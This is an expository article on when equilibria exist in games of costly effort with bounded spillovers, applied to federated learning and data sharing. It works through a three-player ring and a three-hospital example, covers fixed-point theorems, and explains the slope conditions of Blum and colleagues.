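# When an equilibrium exists in games of costly effort with bounded spillovers

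## Effort games, best responses and fixed points

In an effort game, several players each decide how much effort to put into something that benefits more than one of them. Each player bears the full cost of its own effort, in time, money or data, while part of the benefit goes to others. Examples include neighbours maintaining a private road and hospitals combining their patient records to train a diagnostic model. Every player would do less if the others did enough, so each player's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a set of efforts, one for each player, such that no player wants to change its own effort given what the others contribute. Some effort games have no equilibrium. Whether one exists depends on how sharply each player's outcome responds to its own effort and to other people's, and on which amounts of effort the players can choose.

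### Public goods and shared data

Economists have long studied the problem under the name of public goods. A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, such as street lighting, and a free rider is someone who enjoys it without paying. The general model of voluntary contributions in *On the private provision of public goods* has exactly one equilibrium under very weak assumptions. In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) let the benefit spread along the links of a social network, so it matters who contributes as well as how much. They found that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride, and that many networks have no other kind. A new link gives people access to more of the good but also weakens their reason to contribute.

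Whether an equilibrium exists is clear in both models, but not in some versions of the game that came from machine learning. Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. In each round of training, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each participant improves the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which the server averages into a new model.

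Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, point out that the finished model is a public good. Every participant benefits from its accuracy, however little that participant contributed, but each must do its own computing and data preparation and take on its own privacy risk. A participant that has reached the accuracy it needs therefore has a reason to hold back further data. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, proved that a group of such participants has an equilibrium when results respond to effort at suitably bounded rates, and they constructed a case that has none. Both papers simplify training by treating the contributed data as one pool from which the server learns. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that real federated algorithms only approximate the model that such a pool would yield.

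### Three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals want a model that detects a rare disease in scans. Each hospital i decides how many of its own scans a radiologist will label for training. This number is the hospital's effort, θ_i, and θ is the list (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃).

The result u_i(θ) is how well the trained model performs on the patients of hospital i, not counting the cost of labelling. It depends on the whole list θ because all three hospitals train the same model. The effect of one hospital's effort on another's result is a spillover. Hospital i also has a target μ_i, the lowest performance at which it would use the model, which it wants to reach with as few labelled scans as possible. If the other two hospitals contributed nothing, it would have to label ϑ_i scans, its stand-alone effort.

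Spillovers between hospitals differ in size because their patients differ. A hospital for the elderly gains little from the scans of a children's hospital. Procaccia and colleagues measured this effect on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They fixed the size of a training set, varied the share that came from one participant's own data, and trained a classifier 100 times. At each size, that participant's loss (a measure of the model's error) fell steadily as its own share rose, so a sample from elsewhere helped it less than one of its own.

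The simplest formula for a player's result is a weighted sum of everyone's efforts. In the linear version of the game that Blum and colleagues study, player j's effort is multiplied by a weight W_ij, between 0 and 1, that measures how much a unit of that effort benefits player i. Such weights arise, for example, if player i earns a reward whenever anyone's sample turns up a particular kind of case, in proportion to how common that kind is among player i's own cases. The weight then measures how much the two players' populations overlap, so a unit of i's effort helps j exactly as much as a unit of j's effort helps i.

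### The three-player ring

The running example drops that symmetry. In the three-player ring, each player gets help from the one before it and from nobody else: player 1 helps player 2, player 2 helps player 3, and player 3 helps player 1. Effort can take any value from 0 up, fractions included. The results are

u₁ = θ₁ + wθ₃

u₂ = θ₂ + wθ₁

u₃ = θ₃ + wθ₂

or u_i = θ_i + wθ_(i−1) for short, where the player before player 1 is player 3. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the size of the spillover: one unit of the previous player's effort is worth w units of one's own. All three players have the same target μ.

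The result here is the amount of useful data, so it is measured in units of effort. Accuracy does not rise in a straight line with data, but as long as more useful data always means more accuracy, a target for one translates into a target for the other.

How little can player i do? It already receives wθ_(i−1) from the player before it, so it has to supply the remainder, μ − wθ_(i−1). If the help alone exceeds the target, the remainder is negative, and since nobody can contribute less than nothing, the player contributes 0. Its best response, the effort it would choose given the efforts of the others, is therefore

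max(0, μ − wθ_(i−1)).

Take w = 0.5 and μ = 1. A player on its own would need an effort of 1, and no player ever needs more than that. Help from the neighbour is then at most 0.5, so the remainder stays positive and the maximum with 0 never comes into play. At an equilibrium all three players give their best responses at once:

θ₁ = 1 − 0.5θ₃, θ₂ = 1 − 0.5θ₁, θ₃ = 1 − 0.5θ₂.

Substituting the third equation into the first, and then the second into the result, gives θ₁ = 0.75 − 0.125θ₁. Hence θ₁ = 2/3, and the other two equations also give 2/3, so the ring has exactly one equilibrium. For other values of w and μ, the same steps give an effort of μ/(1 + w) for each player.

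In the hospital example, let one unit stand for 900 labelled scans. Each hospital labels 600 and gets the equivalent of another 300 from its neighbour's 600, which gives it the 900 it would have to label itself if it were alone. If one hospital cuts back to 540 while the others stay at 600, it has 540 + 300 = 840 useful scans and misses its target. A smaller cut fails too, because the hospital had exactly 900 useful scans before. The cut also leaves the next hospital short, with 870 useful scans, but the equilibrium test concerns only the hospital that changes its effort. If all three labelled 900, each would have 1,350 useful scans and meet its target. Those efforts are not an equilibrium, because any one hospital could drop to 450 and still meet its target.

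### Nash equilibrium and stable equilibrium

A strategy is whatever a player can choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. As Nash (1951) wrote in *Non-Cooperative Games*, "each player's strategy is optimal against those of the others".

To apply the definition, one has to know what a player is trying to maximise. A common choice is the result minus the cost of effort. In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026), for instance, each participant picks a number of samples between 0 and a cap. Leave aside any payments between participants, and a list of efforts θ is a Nash equilibrium of that game if, for every player i and every alternative effort θ′_i within the cap,

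u_i(θ) − c_i(θ_i) ≥ u_i(θ′_i, θ_−i) − c_i(θ′_i).

Here c_i is the cost of effort, and (θ′_i, θ_−i) is the list in which player i switches to θ′_i and everyone else's choice stays the same.

Each of the three hospitals aims to reach a target accuracy rather than weighing accuracy against cost in this way. For such players, Blum and colleagues define a stable equilibrium as a set of efforts at which every player meets its target and none could cut its own effort and still meet it. Only cuts need checking, because extra effort is costly and a player that has already met its target gains nothing from it. A stable equilibrium is thus a Nash equilibrium among players who put the target first and, once they have met it, prefer less effort to more.

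Such an equilibrium may not be a good outcome. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with two players, Alice and Bob, who both need to see two kinds of case. Alice mostly meets one kind and Bob the other, so it is an equilibrium for each to take a single sample. In another equilibrium, one player contributes nothing and the other keeps sampling until the kind they rarely meet turns up. The rarer that kind is, the more samples this takes, but neither player can do better by changing only their own effort.

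A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as labelling 600 scans. A mixed strategy is a lottery over definite choices, such as a coin toss between 500 and 700. A game can have an equilibrium in mixed strategies but none in pure strategies. The usual example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever definite choices they make, the loser would have done better to show the other side, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If both toss their coins, neither can improve their chances by switching strategy, so this is an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

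Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has a mixed equilibrium, in which players may randomize over their strategies. In effort games, the existence question is mainly about pure strategies, because randomized effort is often impractical. A hospital, for example, plans its labelling budget as a single number, and a lottery over budgets is hard to put in a contract. In the game that Procaccia and colleagues study, where contributions are whole numbers of samples, a mixed equilibrium always exists but a pure one may not.

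### An equilibrium as a fixed point

Finding the equilibrium of the ring meant solving three best-response equations at once, and the same step works in any game with targets. For a list of efforts θ, let f_i(θ) be player i's best response, the smallest effort with which it meets its target when the other players exert their efforts in θ. The best responses of all the players form another list of efforts, f(θ), and the function f is called the best-response map.

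In the ring with w = 0.5 and μ = 1, the map takes (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because each player receives half a unit of help and needs to add only half a unit of effort. It takes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), because players with less help have to do more. It maps (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) to itself.

A list that a map sends to itself is a fixed point of the map. The fixed points of f are exactly the stable equilibria. If f(θ) = θ, each player's effort is the smallest that meets its target, so no player can cut effort without missing its target. Conversely, at a stable equilibrium no player can cut, so each is at the smallest effort that works, and f leaves the list unchanged. The game therefore has an equilibrium if and only if f has a fixed point, and mathematicians have general theorems about when maps have fixed points.

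### Brouwer's theorem

Blum and colleagues rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, proved around 1910. By this theorem, every continuous map of a non-empty, compact and convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. In an effort game, each point in the set is a list of efforts.

A map is continuous if it has no jumps. For the best-response map, this means that a small enough change in efforts produces only a small change in best responses. In the ring, a change of 0.01 in one player's effort changes the next player's best response by 0.005.

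A compact set of efforts is bounded and includes its end points. An example is the set of all efforts from 0 to 1 inclusive. If effort had no upper limit, a rule that raises every effort by one unit would be continuous but have no fixed point. The end points matter too, because a rule that moves every effort halfway towards 1 has its only fixed point at 1, and has none if 1 is excluded.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. For efforts, this means that any weighted average of two available lists of efforts must also be available, which isn't the case when efforts must be whole numbers. The rim of a wheel isn't convex either, and a quarter turn of the wheel is continuous but moves every point on the rim, so it has no fixed point there.

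Finally, the best-response map must send the set into itself. Help from others never raises the effort a player needs, so player i's best response lies between 0 and the stand-alone effort ϑ_i whatever the others do. In the ring with μ = 1, the lists of three efforts between 0 and 1 form a solid cube, which is compact and convex, and the map sends every point of the cube to a point of the cube.

When effort is a single number rather than a list, a drawing shows why the theorem holds. The graph of the map sits in a square, with the effort going in along the bottom and the response up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The response equals the effort wherever the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so each meeting point is a fixed point. The graph starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because no response is below 0, and ends on or below it at the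 right edge, because no response is above 1. Since the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

The ring produces such a drawing if all three players contribute the same amount x. The best response is then 1 − 0.5x, a line that falls from 1 at the left edge to 0.5 at the right and crosses the diagonal at x = 2/3. A graph with a jump could pass from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. With more players the proof is much harder, but the conclusion is the same. The theorem establishes only that a fixed point exists. A map may have several, and the theorem does not provide a method for finding any of them.

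Brouwer's theorem applies when each list of efforts has a single best response, while Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 version allows more than one. If the possible lists form a compact convex set, each list has a non-empty, convex set of best responses, and limits of best responses are best responses to the limiting efforts, then some list is a best response to itself.

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) used Kakutani's theorem to give his first proof that finite games have equilibria. He described an equilibrium as a "self-countering" set of strategies, in which each is a best reply to the rest. He needed Kakutani's theorem because a player in a finite game can have many equally good replies. A year later he found a proof that used only Brouwer's theorem. When players have targets, Brouwer's theorem is enough from the start, because each player has at most one smallest effort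 that reaches its target.

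## First step: state what each player wants

In the three-player ring, each unit of effort a player adds raises its result by one unit, but how much effort it chooses depends on what it wants. If effort costs nothing, the player will do as much as it can. If it has a target, it will stop when it reaches it. If it weighs benefit against cost, it will stop once the benefit of another unit no longer justifies the cost. So "the payoff rises with own effort" means different things in different games, and a condition that guarantees an equilibrium in one can be trivial or inapplicable in another. In what follows, a player's payoff is whatever it tries to maximise, as distinct from its result u_i.

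### Free effort

Suppose each player can exert any effort from 0 to a cap C_i and wants only the largest possible result, however much effort that takes. If u_i never falls as θ_i rises, player i can do no better than exert C_i, whatever the others do, so everyone exerting their cap is a Nash equilibrium. Proving this doesn't require a fixed-point theorem, and it holds however large the spillovers are, even if results are discontinuous. In the ring with a cap of 1, all three players exerting 1 is the only equilibrium, because each player's result strictly increases with its own effort.

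Without a cap on effort, there is no equilibrium. A strictly rising payoff has no maximum over all efforts from 0 up, so no player has a best response. This is true even if the result is bounded. For example, an accuracy of 1 − 2^(−θ) stays below 1, but contributing more data always raises it slightly. There is also no best response if the range of efforts excludes its upper end point, as the range of all efforts below 1 does.

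### A target at least effort

Stable equilibrium suits players who, like the three hospitals, minimise their own effort subject to u_i(θ) ≥ μ_i. If a player's result rises with its own effort, the player can make up any shortfall by working more, but it has no reason to continue to the cap once it meets the target. If the rise is strict, at most one effort level meets the target exactly. In the ring with w = 0.5 and a target of 1, each player stops at an effort of 2/3.

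It is possible to write the target game as a game of benefit minus cost. In the model of Procaccia and colleagues, the target is that the trained model's error on the player's own kind of data stays below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Player i contributes m_i samples and has the payoff

a_i(m) − c_i m_i,

where a_i(m) is 1 if the contributions m meet player i's target and 0 if they do not, and c_i is the cost of a sample. The model also assumes that reaching the target alone would cost the player less than 1, the value of reaching it. No player that misses its target is then at a best response, because it could go it alone and come out ahead. At a Nash equilibrium every target is therefore met, and nobody can cut and still meet theirs, which is the definition of a stable equilibrium.

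The payoff in this version jumps when the player reaches the target. Suppose a ring player's neighbour exerts 2/3, the target is worth 2, and a unit of effort costs 1. The player's payoff starts at 0, falls to almost −2/3 as effort approaches 2/3, jumps to 4/3 at 2/3, and then falls again. The usual existence theorems for benefit minus cost do not allow such a jump, so the target game needs a separate theorem.

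### Benefit minus cost

A player that smoothly trades off its result, u_i(θ), against its cost of effort, c_i(θ_i), maximises its net payoff, u_i(θ) − c_i(θ_i), and the equilibrium concept is Nash equilibrium. The result can keep rising with the player's own effort while the net payoff rises and then falls.

Let the result in the ring be 2 ln(1 + x_i), where ln is the natural logarithm and x_i = θ_i + 0.5θ_(i−1) is the player's useful data. Let effort run from 0 to 1 and cost 1 per unit. Extra effort then adds benefit at the rate 2/(1 + x_i), which exceeds the cost until x_i reaches 1. The player therefore raises its useful data to 1, so its best response is max(0, 1 − 0.5θ_(i−1)), the same as with a target of 1, and each player's equilibrium effort is again 2/3.

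Procaccia and colleagues make a general argument of this kind. Under regularity conditions, the contribution that just meets a player's target also maximises accuracy minus cost at some exchange rate between the two. They conclude that a target is a compact way to describe players whose interest in more accuracy diminishes as accuracy rises, and need not mean that accuracy below the target is worthless. But the argument concerns a single optimum. In the ring, the same rate works whatever the neighbour does, because only the total x_i matters. If it matters who supplied the data, the rate can change with the others' efforts, so the target game and the smooth game may have different equilibria.

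Suppose results are linear, with the ring player's result being x_i itself, and effort costs c per unit. Each unit of effort then adds 1 − c to the player's net payoff, so the player chooses the cap if c is below 1, makes no effort if c is above 1, and is indifferent if c equals 1. The neighbour's effort raises the player's payoff but doesn't affect its choice. With targets, the same linear results gave a game in which each player's effort depended on its neighbour's.

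### The standard existence theorem

For players who maximise a net payoff, the standard theorem goes back to papers that Gerard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan each published in 1952. A Nash equilibrium in pure strategies exists if

- each player's set of strategies is non-empty, compact and convex,
- each player's payoff is continuous in the whole list of strategies, and
- each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own strategy.

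A payoff is quasi-concave in a player's own effort if, for any payoff level, the efforts that yield at least that much form an interval. The payoff may rise and then fall, but it cannot have two peaks with a dip between them. Concavity is stricter and requires that each additional unit of effort adds no more to the payoff than the one before. J. B. Rosen's 1965 theory of concave games assumes concavity and also gives conditions under which the equilibrium is unique.

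The proof uses each assumption to apply Kakutani's theorem to the best responses. Because the set is compact and the payoff continuous, every player has a best response. Quasi-concavity makes the set of best responses convex, so if two efforts are both best, every effort between them is too. Continuity in everyone's efforts ensures that limits of best responses are also best responses. One player's effort can change another's payoff at any rate, as long as the payoff doesn't jump.

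The quasi-concavity condition applies to the net payoff (the result minus the cost of effort), not to the result alone. A result that rises with a player's own effort is always quasi-concave in that effort, because the efforts that yield at least a given result are all those from some point up. Subtracting a cost can destroy this property. The sum of two concave functions is always concave, so a concave result minus a convex cost (one where each extra unit of effort adds at least as much cost as the one before) gives a concave net payoff. This is why applied work tends to assume concavity.

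### The theorem applied to shared data

In *Incentives in Federated Learning*, Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues apply the theorem to data sharing. They assume that each player's result is continuous in all players' contributions and concave in the player's own, and that each player's cost is increasing and convex. They then use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a Nash equilibrium exists, and note that this also follows directly from Rosen's theorem.

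The compact range is easy to obtain. If player i's result can never exceed A_i, and τ_i is the effort at which its cost reaches A_i, then the player would do better to contribute nothing than to contribute more than τ_i. We can therefore limit its efforts to the range from 0 to τ_i without loss. In the paper's experiments, the result is an accuracy, which cannot exceed 1, and each sample costs 0.005, so no participant would want to supply more than 200.

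An equilibrium of this kind can leave all the work to one player. In an example from Murhekar and colleagues, two players each receive 8 − 1/(θ₁ + θ₂), and effort costs player 1 five per unit and player 2 four. Player 2 stops when total effort reaches 0.5, where extra effort brings in exactly four per unit. This is less than player 1's cost of five, so player 1 contributes nothing. The net payoffs are 6 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. Murhekar and colleagues add payments that refund a share β of the amount by which a player's cost exceeds the average cost of the others, and charge players below that average at the same rate. The payments sum to zero. For β between 0 and 1, they only scale down the player's own cost, so the net payoff stays concave and the existence theorem still applies.

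Murhekar and colleagues describe their setting as more general than that of Blum and colleagues, partly because they put no bounds on slopes. They also note that it covers a type of general learning problem for which the target game can lack an equilibrium. The two results are not quite comparable, because Murhekar and colleagues use a guaranteed accuracy, computed from the total number of samples, and allow fractional contributions. The counterexample of Blum and colleagues uses the true accuracy in a particular problem, with whole numbers of samples and players who learn different things from each other's data. The theorem for concave payoffs also does not include the theorem for targets as a special case, since a target written as a payoff is neither continuous nor concave.

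Some of their accuracy formulas also need care near zero. One, taken from measurements on language models, has the form 1 − α s^(−b), where s is the total amount of data and α and b are positive constants. It is concave, but it falls without limit as s approaches 0. Replacing its negative values with 0 makes it flat at first and then rising, so it is no longer concave. The simplest remedy is to require a minimum contribution. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) lets each participant choose a dataset size between a minimum and a maximum, where the minimum is at least one sample.

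Maleki and colleagues also want the equilibrium to be unique, so they assume that the game is strongly monotone. This condition concerns each player's marginal loss, which is the rate at which its cost minus its result grows with its own effort. For any two lists of efforts, we multiply the change in each player's marginal loss by the change in its effort and add up the products. The sum must be at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between the lists. Their example with linear results and linear costs does not satisfy this, because the marginal losses are constant and the sum is always 0. An equilibrium still exists, but there are many if some player's cost per unit of effort exactly equals its benefit. They treat such cases separately, under the weaker condition that the sum is never negative.

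The concave model has become a common starting point. Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) use it with linear costs in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, and warn that the existence of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that players benefit while moving towards it. In their simulations, players adjusted their contributions step by step towards equilibrium. After 200 rounds, between 79% and 100% of them still had a lower total payoff than if they had trained alone.

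### Without concavity

Murhekar and colleagues also show what can happen when the result is continuous but not concave. Their example is a ring of three players, with efforts between 0 and 1. Let e(x) be the chance that an effort of x succeeds. With one choice of their parameter, e is 0 up to an effort of 0.45, climbs in a straight line to 1 at 0.55, and stays there. Each player needs one success, its own or its neighbour's, so its result is

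e(θ_i) + e(θ_(i−1)) − e(θ_i)e(θ_(i−1)),

and its cost is θ_i/4.

If the neighbour exerts 0.55, success is certain and the player's best response is 0. If the neighbour exerts 0, the best response is 0.55, which gives the player a payoff of 0.8625 after an effort cost of 0.1375. Against any effort in between, the best response is still either 0 or 0.55. In a pure equilibrium, every player therefore exerts one of these two efforts, and neighbours must alternate between them. Three players in a ring cannot alternate, so no pure equilibrium exists.

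Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium if every player's strategy set is compact and all payoffs are continuous, even if the payoffs are not concave. In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses a lottery over the available efforts. Concavity is unnecessary because a weighted average of two lotteries is also a lottery, and each player's expected payoff is linear in their own lottery.

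In the example, one such equilibrium has each player exert 0.55 with probability 0.8625 and 0 otherwise. A player that exerts 0 then succeeds with probability 0.8625, while one that exerts 0.55 succeeds for certain but incurs an effort cost of 0.1375. Both choices give an expected payoff of 0.8625, and every other effort yields less.

A small change to this example gives the target game an equilibrium but leaves the net-payoff game without a pure one. If we add 0.1θ_i to both the result and the cost of each player i, net payoffs do not change, so there is still no pure Nash equilibrium. But the result now rises with own effort at a rate of at least 0.1 everywhere, and with the neighbour's effort at a rate between 0 and 10. Blum and colleagues call results with such bounds well-behaved, and their theorem guarantees a stable equilibrium for any targets that the players could reach alone. The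 graph of e has two kinks, but rounding them off slightly enough changes neither conclusion.

### A net payoff that never falls

*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the well-behaved condition to net payoffs. Each participant k chooses an effort e_k between 0 and 1. Participants spend this effort collecting data that brings the mix of labels in their dataset closer to a reference mix, and δ_k is the distance that remains. The server compares each participant with a randomly chosen peer and pays more when a bound on the gap between their models is smaller. A participant's payoff is this payment minus the cost of the data. The paper assumes that the payment is strictly concave in effort, so each equal increase in effort adds less to the payment than the one before.

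They call payoffs well-behaved if the slope of each player's payoff in their own effort is at least some constant that is 0 or more, and the slope in anyone else's effort is between 0 and another constant. They prove that games with well-behaved payoffs have a pure Nash equilibrium. For the definition they cite Blum and colleagues, who instead apply it to the result before cost and require the slope in own effort to stay above a strictly positive constant.

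Taken literally, the theorem is trivially true and doesn't need the bound on spillovers. If each player's net payoff never falls as their own effort rises, full effort is a best response to whatever the others do, so everyone choosing full effort is an equilibrium. As in the game of free effort, the cost of extra effort never outweighs the payment for it.

The condition also conflicts with another theorem in the same paper, by which a player's best effort is either 0 or a point where the slope of its net payoff is 0. If the net payoff is strictly concave, its slope is negative beyond that point, so a player whose best effort is strictly between 0 and 1 loses payoff by moving from there to full effort. In the ring with logarithmic results, for example, when everyone exerts 1, a player's useful data is 1.5 and the slope of its net payoff is 2/2.5 − 1 = −0.2. The game therefore fails the condition,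 but it still has an equilibrium at 2/3.

Pang and colleagues offer a proof that their payoffs are well-behaved. The slope of a strictly concave payoff is lowest at full effort, so they use its value there as the lower bound. This bound is correct, but they do not show that it is at least 0, and it is negative whenever the best effort is interior.

Their existence proof doesn't use the bounds on slopes. Strict concavity gives each participant exactly one best response to the others' efforts. They argue that this response changes continuously with those efforts, so Brouwer's theorem supplies a fixed point. The proof establishes a special case of the theorem on concave games. If efforts lie between 0 and 1, and net payoffs are continuous and strictly concave in each participant's own effort, then a pure Nash equilibrium exists. This result is sound, and it is more useful than the literal statement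 because it allows interior equilibria.

One gap remains, because the assumption of strict concavity covers the payment and not the cost. In the setting they use for their experiments, the distance is δ_k = exp(−e_k) and the cost is proportional to the reduction in distance. The first units of effort reduce the distance most and so cost most, which makes the cost concave in effort. Subtracting it can undo the concavity of the payment. With a logarithmic payment, Pang and colleagues find that the slope is 0 at two distances,

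δ_k = 1/c ± √(1/c² − δ_k′² − Υ/Φ),

where c is the marginal cost, δ_k′ is the peer's distance, and Υ and Φ are constants from the bound on the gap between the two models. A strictly concave function has at most one such point. At some cost levels both lie within the permitted range. The payoff then dips as effort starts, climbs to a peak and falls again, and the best response can jump from no effort to a substantial one.

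An equilibrium still exists in that example, but for a different reason. A participant earns more from extra effort when its peers work harder, so best responses rise with the efforts of others and any jumps are upward. By a theorem Alfred Tarski published in 1955, any nondecreasing map from such a box of efforts to itself has a fixed point, even if the map is not continuous.

### Envy-free equilibrium

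In a stable equilibrium, no player could do less and still meet its target. Blum and colleagues also consider whether a player would envy another who does less. A list of efforts is an envy-free equilibrium if it meets every target and no player could swap efforts with a player who does less and still meet its own target. The swap changes both players' efforts, since the other player takes on the larger one.

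Such a list always exists if the players can meet their targets. Start with any efforts that meet every target and raise everyone to the highest effort among them. More effort never lowers anyone's result, so all targets are still met, and since all efforts are equal, nobody envies a smaller one. The argument doesn't need continuity or bounds on slopes, and it also works when efforts are whole numbers. Each player only has to be able to match the highest effort.

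Equal contributions are usually not stable. When all three hospitals labelled 900 scans, none could envy another's lighter load, but each could have cut back. In general, anyone whose contribution was raised above what they needed in the argument has a reason to cut back. The equal effort of 2/3 is both stable and envy-free because the ring is symmetric.

A stable equilibrium can leave a player envious. In the equilibrium where Alice does all the sampling and Bob does none, Alice envies Bob, because if they swapped roles, his samples would serve her just as well and she would collect none. She can't just stop sampling, because then neither would have a model.

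An envy-free equilibrium is therefore a standard of fairness for someone who assigns the efforts, such as the coordinator of a hospital network. It does not predict what players will do when each chooses for itself. It also assumes that a unit of effort burdens everyone equally. If one hospital pays its radiologists twice as much as another, the same number of scans is a heavier burden for it. Blum and colleagues also construct games with k players in which every stable or envy-free equilibrium takes at least on the order of √k times the total effort that would be enough to meet all the targets.

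### Choosing the notion

The last column of the table applies each notion to the three-player ring with w = 0.5 and efforts between 0 and 1. If a notion uses a target, the target is 1.

| What matters to the players | Notion | What to check for existence | Efforts in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest result, with free effort | Nash equilibrium | Each player has a highest possible effort, and its result never falls as it works more | 1 each |
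| A target, met with the least effort | Stable equilibrium | The results before cost are well-behaved | 2/3 each |
| The largest result minus cost | Nash equilibrium | Ranges are compact and convex, and net payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave in own effort | 2/3 each, with the logarithmic result and a cost of 1 per unit |
| A target, and no lighter load to envy | Envy-free equilibrium | Some list of efforts meets every target, and everyone can match the highest effort in it | Any equal effort from 2/3 to 1 |

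## Second step: check the slopes and the range of efforts

For players with targets, whether the existence theorem of Blum and colleagues applies depends on how fast a player's result rises with its own effort and how fast it rises with anyone else's. In the three-player ring, these rates are always 1 and w. In most games they change with the players' efforts, so we also need to know which efforts to examine.

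### The well-behaved condition

Consider a box of efforts, in which each player i can choose any effort from 0 to a limit C_i. Results are well-behaved on the box if there are constants c₁ ≥ 0 and c₂ > 0 such that, for every player i and every list of efforts in the box,

- ∂u_i/∂θ_i ≥ c₂, and
- 0 ≤ ∂u_i/∂θ_j ≤ c₁ for every other player j.

∂u_i/∂θ_j is the rate at which player i's result changes when player j alone changes its effort. It is an own slope if j is i, and a cross slope otherwise. An extra unit of a player's own effort must add at least c₂ to its result, and an extra unit of another player's effort must add between 0 and c₁. Blum and colleagues allow different constants for each player, but the smallest c₂ and the largest c₁ satisfy these conditions for every player.

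By the theorem, a stable equilibrium exists if each player can meet its target alone and the results are well-behaved on the box where each player's effort is between 0 and its stand-alone effort ϑ_i.

If the slopes vary continuously, we can show that an equilibrium exists without knowing the constants. A continuous function on a compact set has a smallest and a largest value, so it is enough that own slopes are positive and cross slopes are at least 0 everywhere in the box, including its edges. The upper bound c₁ matters when a result can become infinitely steep, as one containing √θ_j does when θ_j approaches 0.

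### Why stand-alone efforts set the limits

No best response exceeds the stand-alone effort, so the slopes need checking only up to that effort. Own slopes tend to shrink as data accumulate, so a game can pass the test on the box of stand-alone efforts but fail it on a larger box.

The box has no upper limit for a player that cannot meet its target alone. If the others contribute nothing, such a player has no best response. Blum and colleagues assume that every player is self-sufficient, meaning it can meet its target alone. They describe this assumption as without loss of generality, but it excludes some games, including some with no equilibrium. Suppose hospital A needs 500 useful scans and gets no help from hospital B, while each of A's scans is worth half a scan to B. Hospital B needs 900 useful scans but has only 500 of its own to label. If A labelled 800, B would have 500 + 400 = 900,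 and both would meet their targets. But A has no reason to label more than 500, which leaves B with at most 500 + 250 = 750, so the game has no equilibrium. The slopes do not cause this, since the own slopes are 1 and the cross slopes are 0 and 0.5.

An upper limit on ϑ_i can replace its exact value, because results that are well-behaved on a box are also well-behaved on any smaller box inside it. Procaccia and colleagues use a limit from learning theory for players who want an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It is on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε samples, whatever the player's data look like, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is.

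### The procedure

1. Find each player's stand-alone effort ϑ_i. If a player has none, the theorem doesn't apply.
2. Find the smallest own slope on the box of stand-alone efforts. This is c₂, and it must be above 0.
3. Check that no cross slope on the box is negative, and find the largest one. This is c₁.
4. Record the ratio c₁/c₂.

The ratio c₁/c₂ limits how strongly players react to each other. If another player adds a unit of effort, player i's result rises by at most c₁. Each unit of effort player i cuts lowers its result by at least c₂, so it returns to its target after cutting at most c₁/c₂ units. Any finite ratio is enough for existence, but when the ratio is large, a small change by one player can require a large adjustment by another.

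Steps 2 and 3 involve infinitely many lists of efforts, but with diminishing returns only two need checking. *Continuous Submodular Function Maximization* (Bian, Buhmann and Krause, 2020) defines diminishing returns to mean that an extra amount of any one quantity never adds more when there is already more of that quantity or of the others. No slope then rises as any player's effort grows. So the largest cross slope is at the corner where nobody contributes, and the smallest slopes of both kinds are at the opposite corner, where all players exert their stand-alone efforts. For smooth results, the property holds if no second derivative is positive, including the mixed ones that involve two players' efforts.

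### Linear results

If u = Wθ, the own slopes are the diagonal entries W_ii of the matrix W and the cross slopes are the off-diagonal entries W_ij, so c₂ is the smallest diagonal entry and c₁ is the largest off-diagonal entry. The stand-alone effort is μ_i/W_ii. Since the slopes are constant, the size of the box doesn't affect c₁ or c₂. Linear results are well-behaved whenever the diagonal entries are positive and no entry is negative.

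The ring's matrix has rows (1, 0, w), (w, 1, 0) and (0, w, 1), so c₂ = 1, c₁ = w and the ratio is w. Blum and colleagues usually set the diagonal to 1 and cap the other entries at 1, so their ratio is also at most 1.

The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose 60% of player 1's cases are type A and 40% are type B, and player 1 earns 0.6 for every type A case anyone finds and 0.4 for every type B case. One of player 1's own samples is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 to it on average. Player 2 meets only type A cases, so each of its samples is worth 0.6 to player 1. A sample from player 2 therefore helps player 1 more than one of its own, but the results are still well-behaved, with a ratio of 0.6/0.52, or about 1.15.

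### Random coverage

In the linear model, finding the same case twice pays twice. In the random coverage model, a second sighting is worthless. There is a finite set of points, and the label of each is an independent toss of a fair coin, so the label of one point reveals nothing about another. The trained model is right about every point that anyone has sampled and guesses the rest, with an even chance of being right. Let q_ix be the probability that a sample from player i is point x. If player j takes θ_j samples, all of them miss x with probability (1 − q_jx)^θ_j. Player i's expected accuracy is therefore

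u_i(θ) = 1 − ½ Σ_x q_ix Π_j (1 − q_jx)^θ_j,

where the sum is over all points and the product over all players.

This formula is for whole numbers of samples, so Blum and colleagues treat a fractional effort as a lottery between the two neighbouring whole numbers. For example, an effort of 1.4 means one sample with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.4, and each player draws separately. The result is the expected accuracy over the draws. It rises in a straight line between whole numbers, so its slope there is the gain from one more sample.

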